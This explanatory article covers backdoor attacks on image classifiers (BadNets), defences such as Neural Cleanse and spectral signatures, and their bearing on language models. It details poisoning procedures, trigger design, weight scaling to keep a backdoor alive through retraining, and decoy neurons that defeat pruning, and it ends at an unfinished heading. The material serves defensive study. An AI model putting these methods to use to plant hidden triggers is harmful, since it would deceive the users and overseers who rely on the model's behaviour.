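# BadNets, Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures: backdoors in image classifiers and how far the defences carry over to large language models

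## What is a backdoored model, and what can a defender inspect?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the model works as its user expects. In the best-known example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model to sort pictures of American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a version trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on such pictures would have seen nothing odd. When a yellow square the size of a Post-it note was on a stop sign, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign about nine times in ten, which might lead a car relying on the model to drive through a junction without stopping.

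Two defences followed soon after. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues searched a finished model for the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) searched the training data for the examples that had taught the model the backdoor. Both teams worked on image classifiers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ in ways that affect the attack and both defences.

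### How a classifier learns, and how it learns a backdoor

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and picks one label (or class) for it from a fixed list. To build one, a developer collects a training set, which is a large number of images each paired with its correct label. The developer then uses an optimisation procedure to find rules that fit these examples, rather than writing by hand the rules that separate, say, a stop sign from a warning sign.

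What the procedure adjusts is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Gu and colleagues write the network as a function F_Θ, where Θ stands for all the parameters together. An image goes in as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. A list of probabilities comes out, one for each label, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. In between, the network computes in layers. Layer *i* takes the numbers a_(i−1) from the layer before it, multiplies them by its weights w_i, adds offsets b_i, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function φ:

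a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The numbers in a_i are the layer's activations, and the whole vector is the image's representation at that layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones to combinations of these, such as faces or objects, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Two photographs of stop signs in different light can therefore have very different pixels but similar representations near the end of a good network. The spectral signatures method depends on this because it compares representations rather than pixels.

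Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, and large when the network is confident of a wrong label. The aim is to find the parameters with the smallest total loss over all S training images, where x_i is an image and z_i its label:

Θ* = argmin_Θ Σ_(i=1…S) L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the usual method is gradient descent. The computer works out whether a tiny increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

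The formula takes no account of whether a label is true. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred images of stop signs with yellow squares to the training set and labels them "speed limit". Gradient descent will push the network to learn both the real signs and the rule that a yellow square means "speed limit", because both lower its loss. The altered images are poisoned samples, the yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target. The poisoning rate, usually written ε, is the share of poisoned samples in a set. The choice of set matters a good deal. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, 250 poisoned images made up about 5% of a single class but only about 0.5% of the whole training set.

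Two numbers describe how well such an attack has worked. C(x) is the label the model predicts for image x, and G(x) is the same image with the trigger added. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images for which C(x) is the correct label. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images for which C(G(x)) is the target. The attacker wants both to be high. Terms vary between papers. For example, *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, calls clean accuracy "benign accuracy".

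### Why ordinary testing misses it

A careful buyer tests a model before using it. The standard test uses a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user sets a minimum accuracy a* and accepts the model if it reaches a* on the validation set.

Testing a model on ordinary validation images measures only its clean accuracy. If none of the images carries the trigger, the score will be the same whether the attack success rate is 0% or 100%. Adding more clean images only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. If one photograph in a million happens to contain something close enough to the trigger, a random validation set of 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, a single wrong answer among 10,000 looks like any other mistake.

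*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on past applicants it kept out of the training data and finds it accurate. But the firm can still sell customers instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the model will approve the loan.

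Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can be far harder to find than a rare input. Their first construction adds a component to any classifier that checks whether part of the input is a valid cryptographic signature and, if it is, overrides the output. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no one without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Someone inspecting the network might still notice the signature checker, which they did not try to hide. With their second construction, an inspector can't detect the backdoor even after seeing every weight and all the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer, and the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training.

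Neither construction relies on poisoned samples, which BadNets and most later attacks have used. So defences may still work against ordinary backdoors, even though the proofs rule out a detector guaranteed to detect every backdoor an attacker could build.

### Adversarial examples and cruder poisoning

Stickers can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. The classifier mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving car. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed to exploit a flaw the model already had.

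The two attacks look alike from the roadside, but the work behind them runs in opposite directions. Eykholt and colleagues took the trained network as given and computed a pattern to suit it. In the simplest form of their method, they searched for the alteration δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

The first term keeps the alteration small, and the second is the loss measured against the wrong label y* that the attacker wants. They then extended the search over many views of the sign, so that one set of stickers would work from different distances and angles. A BadNets attacker chooses the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the pattern can be anything, even a Post-it note. But the attacker must get access to the model or its data before the user does.

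An adversarial alteration usually fails when someone copies it onto another image, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas a trigger is meant to work on arbitrary images. However, researchers have also found "universal" adversarial patterns that make networks without backdoors misclassify many images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a related problem called "natural trojans". A model may learn a shortcut from clean data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can then exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. A defender who discovers a small pattern that sends many images to one label has found a weakness, but the pattern alone may not show whether anyone planted it.

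Backdoor attacks are a type of poisoning attack, in which the attacker interferes with training. Older, cruder poisoning attacks only try to make the model worse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions early attacks on spam filters in which the attacker filled spam messages with words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages. Damage of this kind usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a jointly trained model in which poisoning 10% of the data caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time, and they note that any validation set containing that class would expose the problem. Mislabelling also doesn't have to involve a trigger. If an attacker trains a face recogniser to identify Barack Obama as Bill Gates, Wang and colleagues count that as ordinary poisoning, because the error occurs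 without any added pattern.

### What the defender holds

How a user might come to own a backdoored model decides what there is to inspect. Three situations cover most cases.

In the first case, the user outsources the training by sending a description of the network and a training set to a cloud service, which returns the trained parameters. A dishonest trainer can add poisoned samples, change the settings of the training run or even write some of the weights by hand. The trainer can change almost anything except the design of the network, because the user specified it and would notice a change.

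In the second, the user downloads a finished model and perhaps trains it a little further for a new purpose. The attacker controlled everything up to the model's release. Reese and colleagues report that their programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

In the third case, the user trains the model, but on data that an attacker has tampered with, such as images gathered from the web. Tran and colleagues assume this kind of attack, in which the attacker may know the network design and training algorithm but can influence only the data.

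| Situation | Data the model actually learned from | Control of training | Finished model | Defence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User outsources training | No; the trainer may have altered the user's copy | No | Yes | Neural Cleanse |
| User downloads a model | Usually no | No, except for further training | Yes, unless the supplier only answers queries over the internet | Neural Cleanse, if the user has the weights and some clean labelled samples |
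| User trains on outside data | Yes, poisoned samples included | Yes | Yes, after training | Spectral signatures; also Neural Cleanse, if the user has some samples known to be clean |

The last column follows from what each method needs. Neural Cleanse needs the trained model, correctly labelled clean samples on which to try out candidate triggers, and computing power, but not the training set. A defender uses it to find out whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which label is the target and roughly what the trigger looks like. Spectral signatures need the training set with the poisoned samples still in it, an upper estimate of how many there are, and the means to train a network on that set, remove the suspicious samples and train again. A defender uses them to decide which samples to remove, without having to work out what the trigger is.

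Ranking Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures by a single detection score therefore makes little sense. Someone who has downloaded a model without its data cannot use spectral signatures, however accurate they are. In the outsourcing case, the user has a training set to scan, but if the trainer added the poisoned samples later, the user's copy is clean and the scan will find nothing. A user can run both defences only in the third situation, by cleaning the data first and then checking the retrained model.

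### The same problem with text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The fixed list of tokens a model can handle is its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next, which is called next-token prediction. To write a reply, the system picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

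Seen this way, a language model is a classifier whose labels are the vocabulary, and developers train it in much the same way, with layers, a loss and gradient descent. For a text of tokens x_1 … x_T the loss is

−Σ_(t=1…T) log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

so the model does better the more probability it gave to each token that really came next. No one has to label anything by hand, since the text supplies its own answers. Developers first pre-train a model in this way on enormous amounts of text. NIST cites one estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would call for about 11 trillion tokens, which is why developers collect text from all over the web and cannot read most of it. Then comes fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, for instance questions paired with good answers. An attacker may get poisoned samples into either stage, or may publish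 a finished model that already has a backdoor.

Backdoors in language models differ from those in image classifiers in two ways that matter later. Tokens are discrete, so a search that changes the input in small steps, as one can with a pixel's brightness, does not apply directly to text. The target is also seldom a single label. It may be a particular sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, so a defender cannot check every possible target in turn, as they could with three types of road sign.

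Defenders of language models also differ in what they have access to. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, distinguishes two kinds of defender, one who fine-tunes a model on outside data and one who receives a finished model and can examine its parameters. In both cases, the defender doesn't know the trigger in advance.

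## How did BadNets put backdoors into image classifiers?

In BadNets, a user outsources training to a dishonest trainer, who can change almost anything except the network's design. Gu and colleagues asked whether this attacker could hide a second behaviour in the network's parameters alone.

### A second network inside the first

A trainer who could change the network's design could easily add a backdoor. They could leave the honest network as it is, add a second network that detects only the trigger, and merge the two with a final layer. That layer would output the attacker's label when the trigger is detected and the honest network's label otherwise. Gu and colleagues drew this design as an illustration but ruled it out because the extra parts would reveal the attack. Their experiments test whether one ordinary network can learn weights that perform the functions of all three parts.

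Let P(x) be 1 if image x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let l(x) be the label the attacker wants for x. The backdoored network has to reach the user's minimum accuracy a* on clean validation images, which the attacker never sees. Whenever P(x) = 1, it also has to output l(x), which differs from the label an honestly trained network would output.

The trainer gets such a network by poisoning the training set:

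1. Pick a share p of the training images at random.
2. Copy each of these images and add the trigger to the copy.
3. Give each copy the label the attacker wants, and leave the originals alone.
4. Train the user's network, with its design unchanged, on the enlarged set.

With G(x) for image x plus the trigger, as before, and B for the images picked in step 1, the trainer is minimising

Σ_(i=1…S) L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) + Σ_(i∈B) L(F_Θ(G(x_i)), l(x_i))

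The first sum is the ordinary training loss, and the attacker adds the second. Because the originals stay in the set, the network trains on many pictures twice, under two different labels, and the two versions differ only in the trigger. The network can lower both sums most easily by learning to detect the trigger. In some runs the training error did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed the step size or the number of images per step, which a dishonest trainer is free to do.

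Because the poisoned copies are added to the original images, the poisoning rate is lower than the share of images copied. If the trainer copies a share p of the images, poisoned samples make up p/(1 + p) of the enlarged set, so copying every image gives a rate of 50%.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter detects one local pattern wherever it occurs. In a fully connected layer, every neuron (one of the numbers the layer computes) takes input from the entire previous layer. Trained without a backdoor, this network classified 99.5% of digits correctly.

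Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner of the image. They first checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

In the single-target attacks, the trigger was meant to make the network read one chosen digit as another. The researchers tested all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. Error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, at worst 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of a network without a backdoor. On triggered images, the networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, a lower error rate than on clean images. The worst pair was 1 read as 5.

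The all-to-all attack is a harder test of the hidden-network idea. The trigger raises each digit's label by one, so a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 7 as an 8. A rule such as "bright pixel means 4" would fail, because the network still has to recognise the digit to give the shifted label. With separate networks, the attack would need two digit classifiers, one of them with shifted labels, and a third network to choose between them. The single backdoored network did it with an average error of 0.56% on triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor.

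Gu and colleagues also compared poisoning 10%, 33% and 50% of the training set. More poisoned samples meant fewer errors on triggered images and more on clean ones. But the attack already worked at 10%, and all the error rates stayed at around 1% or below.

The attack works with far less than 10% of the training set poisoned. A trainer who controls everything has little reason to use fewer poisoned images, and the original experiments did not look for a minimum. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds and frogs. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough. Someone who can add a few pictures to a training set could therefore carry out the basic attack without controlling the training.

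The attack may reduce clean accuracy slightly more on photographs than on digits. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports an attack success rate of 95.03% and a clean accuracy of 91.32% for a CIFAR-10 model with 10% of its training data poisoned. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports a clean accuracy of 93.65% for the same network design without a backdoor.

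### Road signs

Signs photographed from a car are a harder case because they appear at many sizes and angles, and the system has to find them before classifying them. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, in which shared convolutional layers extract features from the whole picture, one sub-network proposes regions that may contain a sign, and another classifies each region. The dataset had 8,612 images of American traffic signs, with a box marking each sign's position.

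The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers pasted them digitally onto the signs and used each sign's bounding box to scale them. They could not tilt a trigger to match its sign, because the data did not record the signs' angles. In the single-target attack, the trigger was meant to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

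| Model | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages in the first column would probably satisfy a buyer. The second column is less favourable to the attacker, because all three models became 3.6 to 12 points worse at recognising real speed-limit signs. Other researchers had already suggested detecting backdoors by looking for low accuracy on the target class, as Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) mention in *Fine-Pruning*. A user who checked each class separately might have suspected the bomb model, but without a clean model for comparison, it would be hard to know whether the 76.3% accuracy was due to a backdoor or just a difficult class.

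In a second attack, the poisoned samples could be signs of any type, each with a random wrong label. With the yellow square as trigger, the backdoored model's accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered ones. The square alone lowered the accuracy of a network trained without poisoned samples by only about 8 points, to 82.0%.

To test a physical trigger, Gu and colleagues put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used a single sign, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work from a moving car, in the rain or at a distance.

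### What the activations showed

If a trained network contains something like a second network that detects the trigger, that second network might be possible to find. Gu and colleagues could see it in the first layer of the all-to-all digit networks, where some filters were dedicated to the bright pixel or the pattern.

BadNets found no such filters in the sign networks. It suggests this is partly because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its detector over several layers. The paper also took the difference between the last convolutional layer's average activations on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of neurons in that layer were active when the trigger was present and inactive when it wasn't, while the trigger hardly affected the other neurons.

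An average like this shows that the neurons respond to the trigger, but not that they cause the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues tested that more directly by deleting neurons, a technique called pruning. They ran clean images through a backdoored model and ranked the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation. They then deleted the least active neurons first and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The first deletions had no effect, because those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered images. The next deletions sharply reduced the attack success rate but had little effect on clean accuracy. The success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and from 98% to 35% in a copy of the random-label sign attack.

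So a defender can sometimes damage a backdoor without knowing the trigger, by removing the parts of the network that clean images don't activate. The finding also suggests that triggered images should produce unusual activations even when they otherwise look ordinary. The spectral signatures method uses these activations to find poisoned samples, and Neural Cleanse uses them to repair a model once it has reconstructed a trigger.

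It seems that ordinary training on poisoned data tends to give a backdoor its own neurons, but an attacker can prevent this. Liu and colleagues took a clean network, pruned its least active neurons and trained the rest on poisoned data, so that the backdoor had to share neurons with the normal task. They then restored the pruned neurons as decoys. When a defender pruned the face recogniser, this removed the decoys first, and by the time the backdoor stopped working, accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%.

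Newer image models may not store the trigger in individual neurons at all. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied models that cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They took n images, ran each one through the model with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in the activations a at a chosen layer:

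r = (1/n) Σ (a(G(x)) − a(x))

The result is a single direction that represents the trigger. Removing this direction from the weights cut the average attack success rate over 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method doesn't work as a defence, because computing the direction requires the trigger. But it is good evidence that something simple inside the network can control a backdoor even when no single neuron does. The exception was an attack on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the photograph set, that blends a faint image over the whole picture.

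### Retraining on Swedish signs

Many users adapt a downloaded model to their own task, which takes less computation than training one from scratch. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this retraining. In their scenario, a user downloads the backdoored American sign model and retrains it, using only clean images, to sort Swedish signs into five categories.

Such transfer learning often keeps the convolutional layers, because they detect shapes that are useful for many tasks, and trains new fully connected layers from scratch. This discards the layers that turned the trigger into a label but keeps the last convolutional layer, which contains the neurons that detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still responded to the trigger in the Swedish model.

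The retrained backdoored model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs. A model adapted from an American one without a backdoor scored 72.7%, so accuracy on clean signs would have given the user no reason to suspect a problem. With the trigger on the signs, the backdoored model's accuracy fell by 13.3 points to 61.6%. The other model's accuracy fell by 2.5 points to 70.2%, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points of the backdoored model's drop.

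This is much weaker than the original attack, and the attacker no longer chooses which class the model outputs. A likely reason is that the trigger neurons rarely or never fired during retraining, so the new layers learned no particular response to them. When the trigger appears, the extra signal from these neurons makes the model misclassify some signs but not others.

To make the attack stronger, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by a factor k before handing the model over. In their 2019 journal version they describe scaling the offsets as well. The sign network uses a non-linear function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so scaling both has a simple effect:

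max(0, k(w · a + b)) = k · max(0, w · a + b)

A silent neuron stays silent, and an active one fires k times as strongly. The results for the Swedish model were:

| Model | Clean signs | Signs with trigger | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| k = 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
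| k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| k = 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by 15.5 points as k rose from 1 to 100, so some of the trigger neurons probably also respond to ordinary Swedish signs. If none of them fired on clean signs, raising k should barely change clean accuracy. Beyond k = 50 the attacker gains very little, because clean and triggered accuracy fall together.

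Gu and colleagues highlight k = 20, where they report that accuracy drops by 3% on clean images and by more than 25% on triggered ones. No single comparison in the table gives both figures. Accuracy on triggered signs is 45.1%, which is 25.1 points below the honest model's 70.2%. Accuracy on clean signs is 4.4 points below the same honest model, 6.6 points below the backdoored model at k = 1, and 3 points below only the model at k = 10. The abstract also gives the 25% figure without mentioning that it depends on strengthening the neurons. An attacker worried about being noticed might prefer k = 10, which lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points against the honest model and still brings accuracy on triggered signs below 50%.

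The Swedish user retrained only part of the network. Liu and colleagues retrained whole networks on clean data, which eliminated the backdoor in their face recogniser but only reduced the success rate of the sign attack from 99.1% to 92.1%. Their explanation is that gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on at least one training image, so a neuron that is inactive on every clean image keeps its weights. When they first pruned the neurons with little or no activity on clean images and then fine-tuned the model, the success rate of the sign attack fell to 28.8%.

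The poisoning rate also matters, because a backdoor planted with more poisoned samples may be easier to remove. For one attack in *BackdoorBench*, fine-tuning on clean images worked much better against a model with a 10% poisoning rate than against one with 5%. Before fine-tuning, the 10% model classified only 92% of those clean images correctly, while the 5% model already classified 99% correctly, which left little for fine-tuning to change.

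The attack works only if users download the attacker's model, so Gu and colleagues also looked at where people got their models. Repositories can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so that users can check that nobody has altered the download. Gu and colleagues found in 2019 that 20 of the 27 model pages they examined on the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular repository at the time, listed no hash. One widely used model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. The download function in Keras, a popular framework, had a bug that stopped it from checking hashes at all. These problems can be fixed, but a correct hash only shows that the file is the one the uploader meant to share, so it doesn't help if the uploader trained the backdoor. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that existing defences against backdoors in pre-trained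 image models still have limitations when users adapt the models to new tasks.

### Where the attack is weak

Anyone who looks through the poisoned training set has a fair chance of noticing the attack, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that finding poisoned images takes little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to score how likely each label was in a training set where 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The roughly 300 images with the least likely labels included about 20 poisoned ones, while a random sample of that size would contain fewer than one on average. A 2025 survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also lists several kinds of automatic check that can expose wrong labels.

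The attack works poorly if the attacker simply uses correct labels instead. Turner and colleagues tried putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the attack success rate went above 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognise a bird without the trigger, so training does little to make it learn the trigger as well. Turner and colleagues got around this by making the poisoned images harder to recognise. This was one of several ways in which later attacks on images became subtler.

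Wrong labels are a weakness in the attack only if the defender has the poisoned data. Users who outsource training or download a finished model usually don't have it.

The triggers are visible. A yellow note on a stop sign is unlikely to alarm a passer-by, but an investigator with photographs of several misread signs would soon notice that they all had one. A small patch may also work only in roughly the same position as in training. In some of the CIFAR-10 tests in *BackdoorBench*, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100.

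BadNets also gives its attacker a lot of control. A dishonest trainer or uploader can adjust the training settings and multiply chosen weights by k, but someone who can only add pictures to a public collection can't. The strengthened version of the transfer attack needs this much control, though the 75-image result shows that the basic attack doesn't.

BadNets has since become a standard first test for new defences. Most of the 16 defences in *BackdoorBench* removed it easily, so a defence that stops BadNets may still fail against an attacker who hides the trigger better.

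## How does Neural Cleanse find and remove a backdoor?

Neural Cleanse takes a trained classifier and some correctly labelled clean images. For each label, it computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to almost any image it is added to. A label that needs a much smaller pattern than the others is probably an attacker's target. Its pattern is an estimate of the trigger, which the user can then use to repair the model.

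Wang and colleagues chose this approach after considering simpler checks. A trigger can have any shape and may cover only a few pixels in a corner, so scanning incoming images for one is hard. Other researchers had suggested checking whether a model's mistakes on clean images lean towards the target label. Wang and colleagues found that this consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a classifier of German traffic signs.

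### A shortcut to one label

A classifier in effect divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. To make it label a dog as a bird, someone has to change the picture enough to move it into the "bird" region. A single pattern that does this for every dog, frog and lorry normally has to be large, because the pictures start in very different parts of the space.

Wang and colleagues illustrate what a backdoor changes with three labels, A, B and C, whose regions lie side by side along a line. In a clean model, an image in C has to cross all of B to reach A. A backdoor with target A adds a second direction, along which the trigger gets stronger. The model assigns label A to any image far enough in that direction, wherever the image lies along the line. An image in C can therefore reach A by a short step in the second direction instead of the longer move across B.

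Let δ_(∀→t) be the size of the smallest change that sends images of every other label to label t, and let |T_t| be the size of a trigger with target t. The trigger is itself a change that does this, so the smallest one can't be larger:

δ_(∀→t) ≤ |T_t|

This holds for any trigger that works on all images. To detect the backdoor, the defender also needs the trigger to be much smaller than the change required for any uninfected label i:

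|T_t| ≪ min_(i≠t) δ_(∀→i)

This second inequality is a reasonable guess, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. It assumes that attackers usually want a trigger people won't notice, and that models usually don't have such easy routes to a label by accident. An attacker can try to break it with a large trigger, several triggers, or one that works only on images of certain classes.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

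To search for a trigger, Wang and colleagues first needed a formula for adding one to an image:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the original image, x' is the image with the trigger, and the pattern Δ is a colour image of the same size. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which applies to its red, green and blue components alike. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays the same, where m is 1, the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two. If a pixel has brightness 100, the pattern has brightness 200 at that point and m is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125.

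The mask for a BadNets sticker would be 1 under the sticker and 0 everywhere else. The search also allows values in between because gradient descent adjusts the mask in small steps, which would be impossible if every value had to be 0 or 1.

For a candidate label y_t, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x')) + λ · ‖m‖₁

with the first term averaged over a set X of clean images. The model is f, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y_t. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Minimising this term therefore pushes the pattern towards one that makes the model choose y_t for all the images.

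The second term keeps the trigger small. ‖m‖₁ is the L1 norm of the mask, which here is the sum of its values. For a mask of zeros and ones it equals the number of pixels covered, so a 4 × 4 sticker has a norm of 16. The colours in Δ do not count towards the size. The weight λ sets the importance of size relative to success in the search.

This search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts m and Δ while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective resembles the one that Eykholt and colleagues used to design stickers for a real stop sign, except that Neural Cleanse measures size by the area covered and looks for one pattern that works on images of every kind.

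Choosing λ is awkward. If it is too small, the search returns a pattern that works but covers more of the image than it needs to. If it is too large, the cheapest solution is an almost empty mask that changes no labels. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the pattern succeeds on more than 99% of the clean images. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the program that runs the search, does this as follows:

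1. Start with λ = 0, so that only success matters.
2. Once the pattern has succeeded at least 99% of the time for ten steps in a row, set λ to a small starting value.
3. After every further ten steps in a row at or above 99%, multiply λ by 1.5, which puts more pressure on the mask to shrink.
4. After ten steps in a row below 99%, divide λ by 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84, to let success recover.
5. Throughout, keep a copy of the smallest mask that has reached 99%.

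The search stops early if the best mask has barely shrunk for 20 steps and λ has already gone both up and down. To keep every mask value m between 0 and 1, the program adjusts an unrestricted number u for each pixel and calculates m = ½ tanh(u) + ½.

Because of this schedule, the search tends to find a pattern that works for every label, infected or not, although the pattern has to be bigger in a clean model. The attack success rate of a reconstructed trigger is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports a test of Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Under four attacks, the reconstructed triggers for the infected class worked 99.3% to 99.5% of the time, within one percentage point of those for other classes. Neural Cleanse has to rely on differences in mask size instead.

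The defender repeats the search for each of the model's N labels, which gives N candidate triggers. Gradient descent does not always find the smallest pattern, so each candidate's size is an upper bound on the true minimum. An overestimate does little harm for an uninfected label, but it could hide the backdoor if it occurs for the infected one.

### Picking out the unusual label

The next step is to decide whether the smallest trigger is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues compare the size of each label's trigger with those of the same model's other labels, using the median absolute deviation (MAD). A fixed limit wouldn't work, since a trigger with a norm of 100 covers about an eighth of a 28 × 28 picture of a digit but only a tiny part of a large photograph.

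Suppose a model has ten labels and the reconstructed triggers have norms of 12, 70, 75, 80, 82, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 83.5, halfway between the two middle values, 82 and 85. The norms' distances from 83.5, from smallest to largest, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 6.5, 8.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5, 26.5 and 71.5. The MAD is the median of these distances, which is 10, halfway between 8.5 and 11.5.

The anomaly index of a label with trigger size s is then

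|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by the constant 1.4826 gives one standard deviation, so the index measures how many standard deviations a label's norm is from the centre. For the label with norm 12, the index is 71.5 / 14.826, or about 4.8.

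| Trigger size | 12 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median | 71.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| Anomaly index | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. In this example it flags only the first label. If the last label's trigger had a norm of 120 instead of 110, its index would have been about 2.5, but the method would still not have flagged it, because an unusually large trigger is not a sign of a backdoor.

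The ordinary mean and standard deviation would make the infected label harder to spot. The ten norms have a mean of 79.9 and a standard deviation of about 25, much of which comes from the outlier itself, so the infected label is only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. One extreme value hardly changes the median or the MAD, so the infected label stands out more clearly when they are used instead.

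Wang and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Trigger sizes can't be negative and their distribution is not symmetrical, as the paper acknowledges, so the percentage is at best approximate.

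### Six infected models

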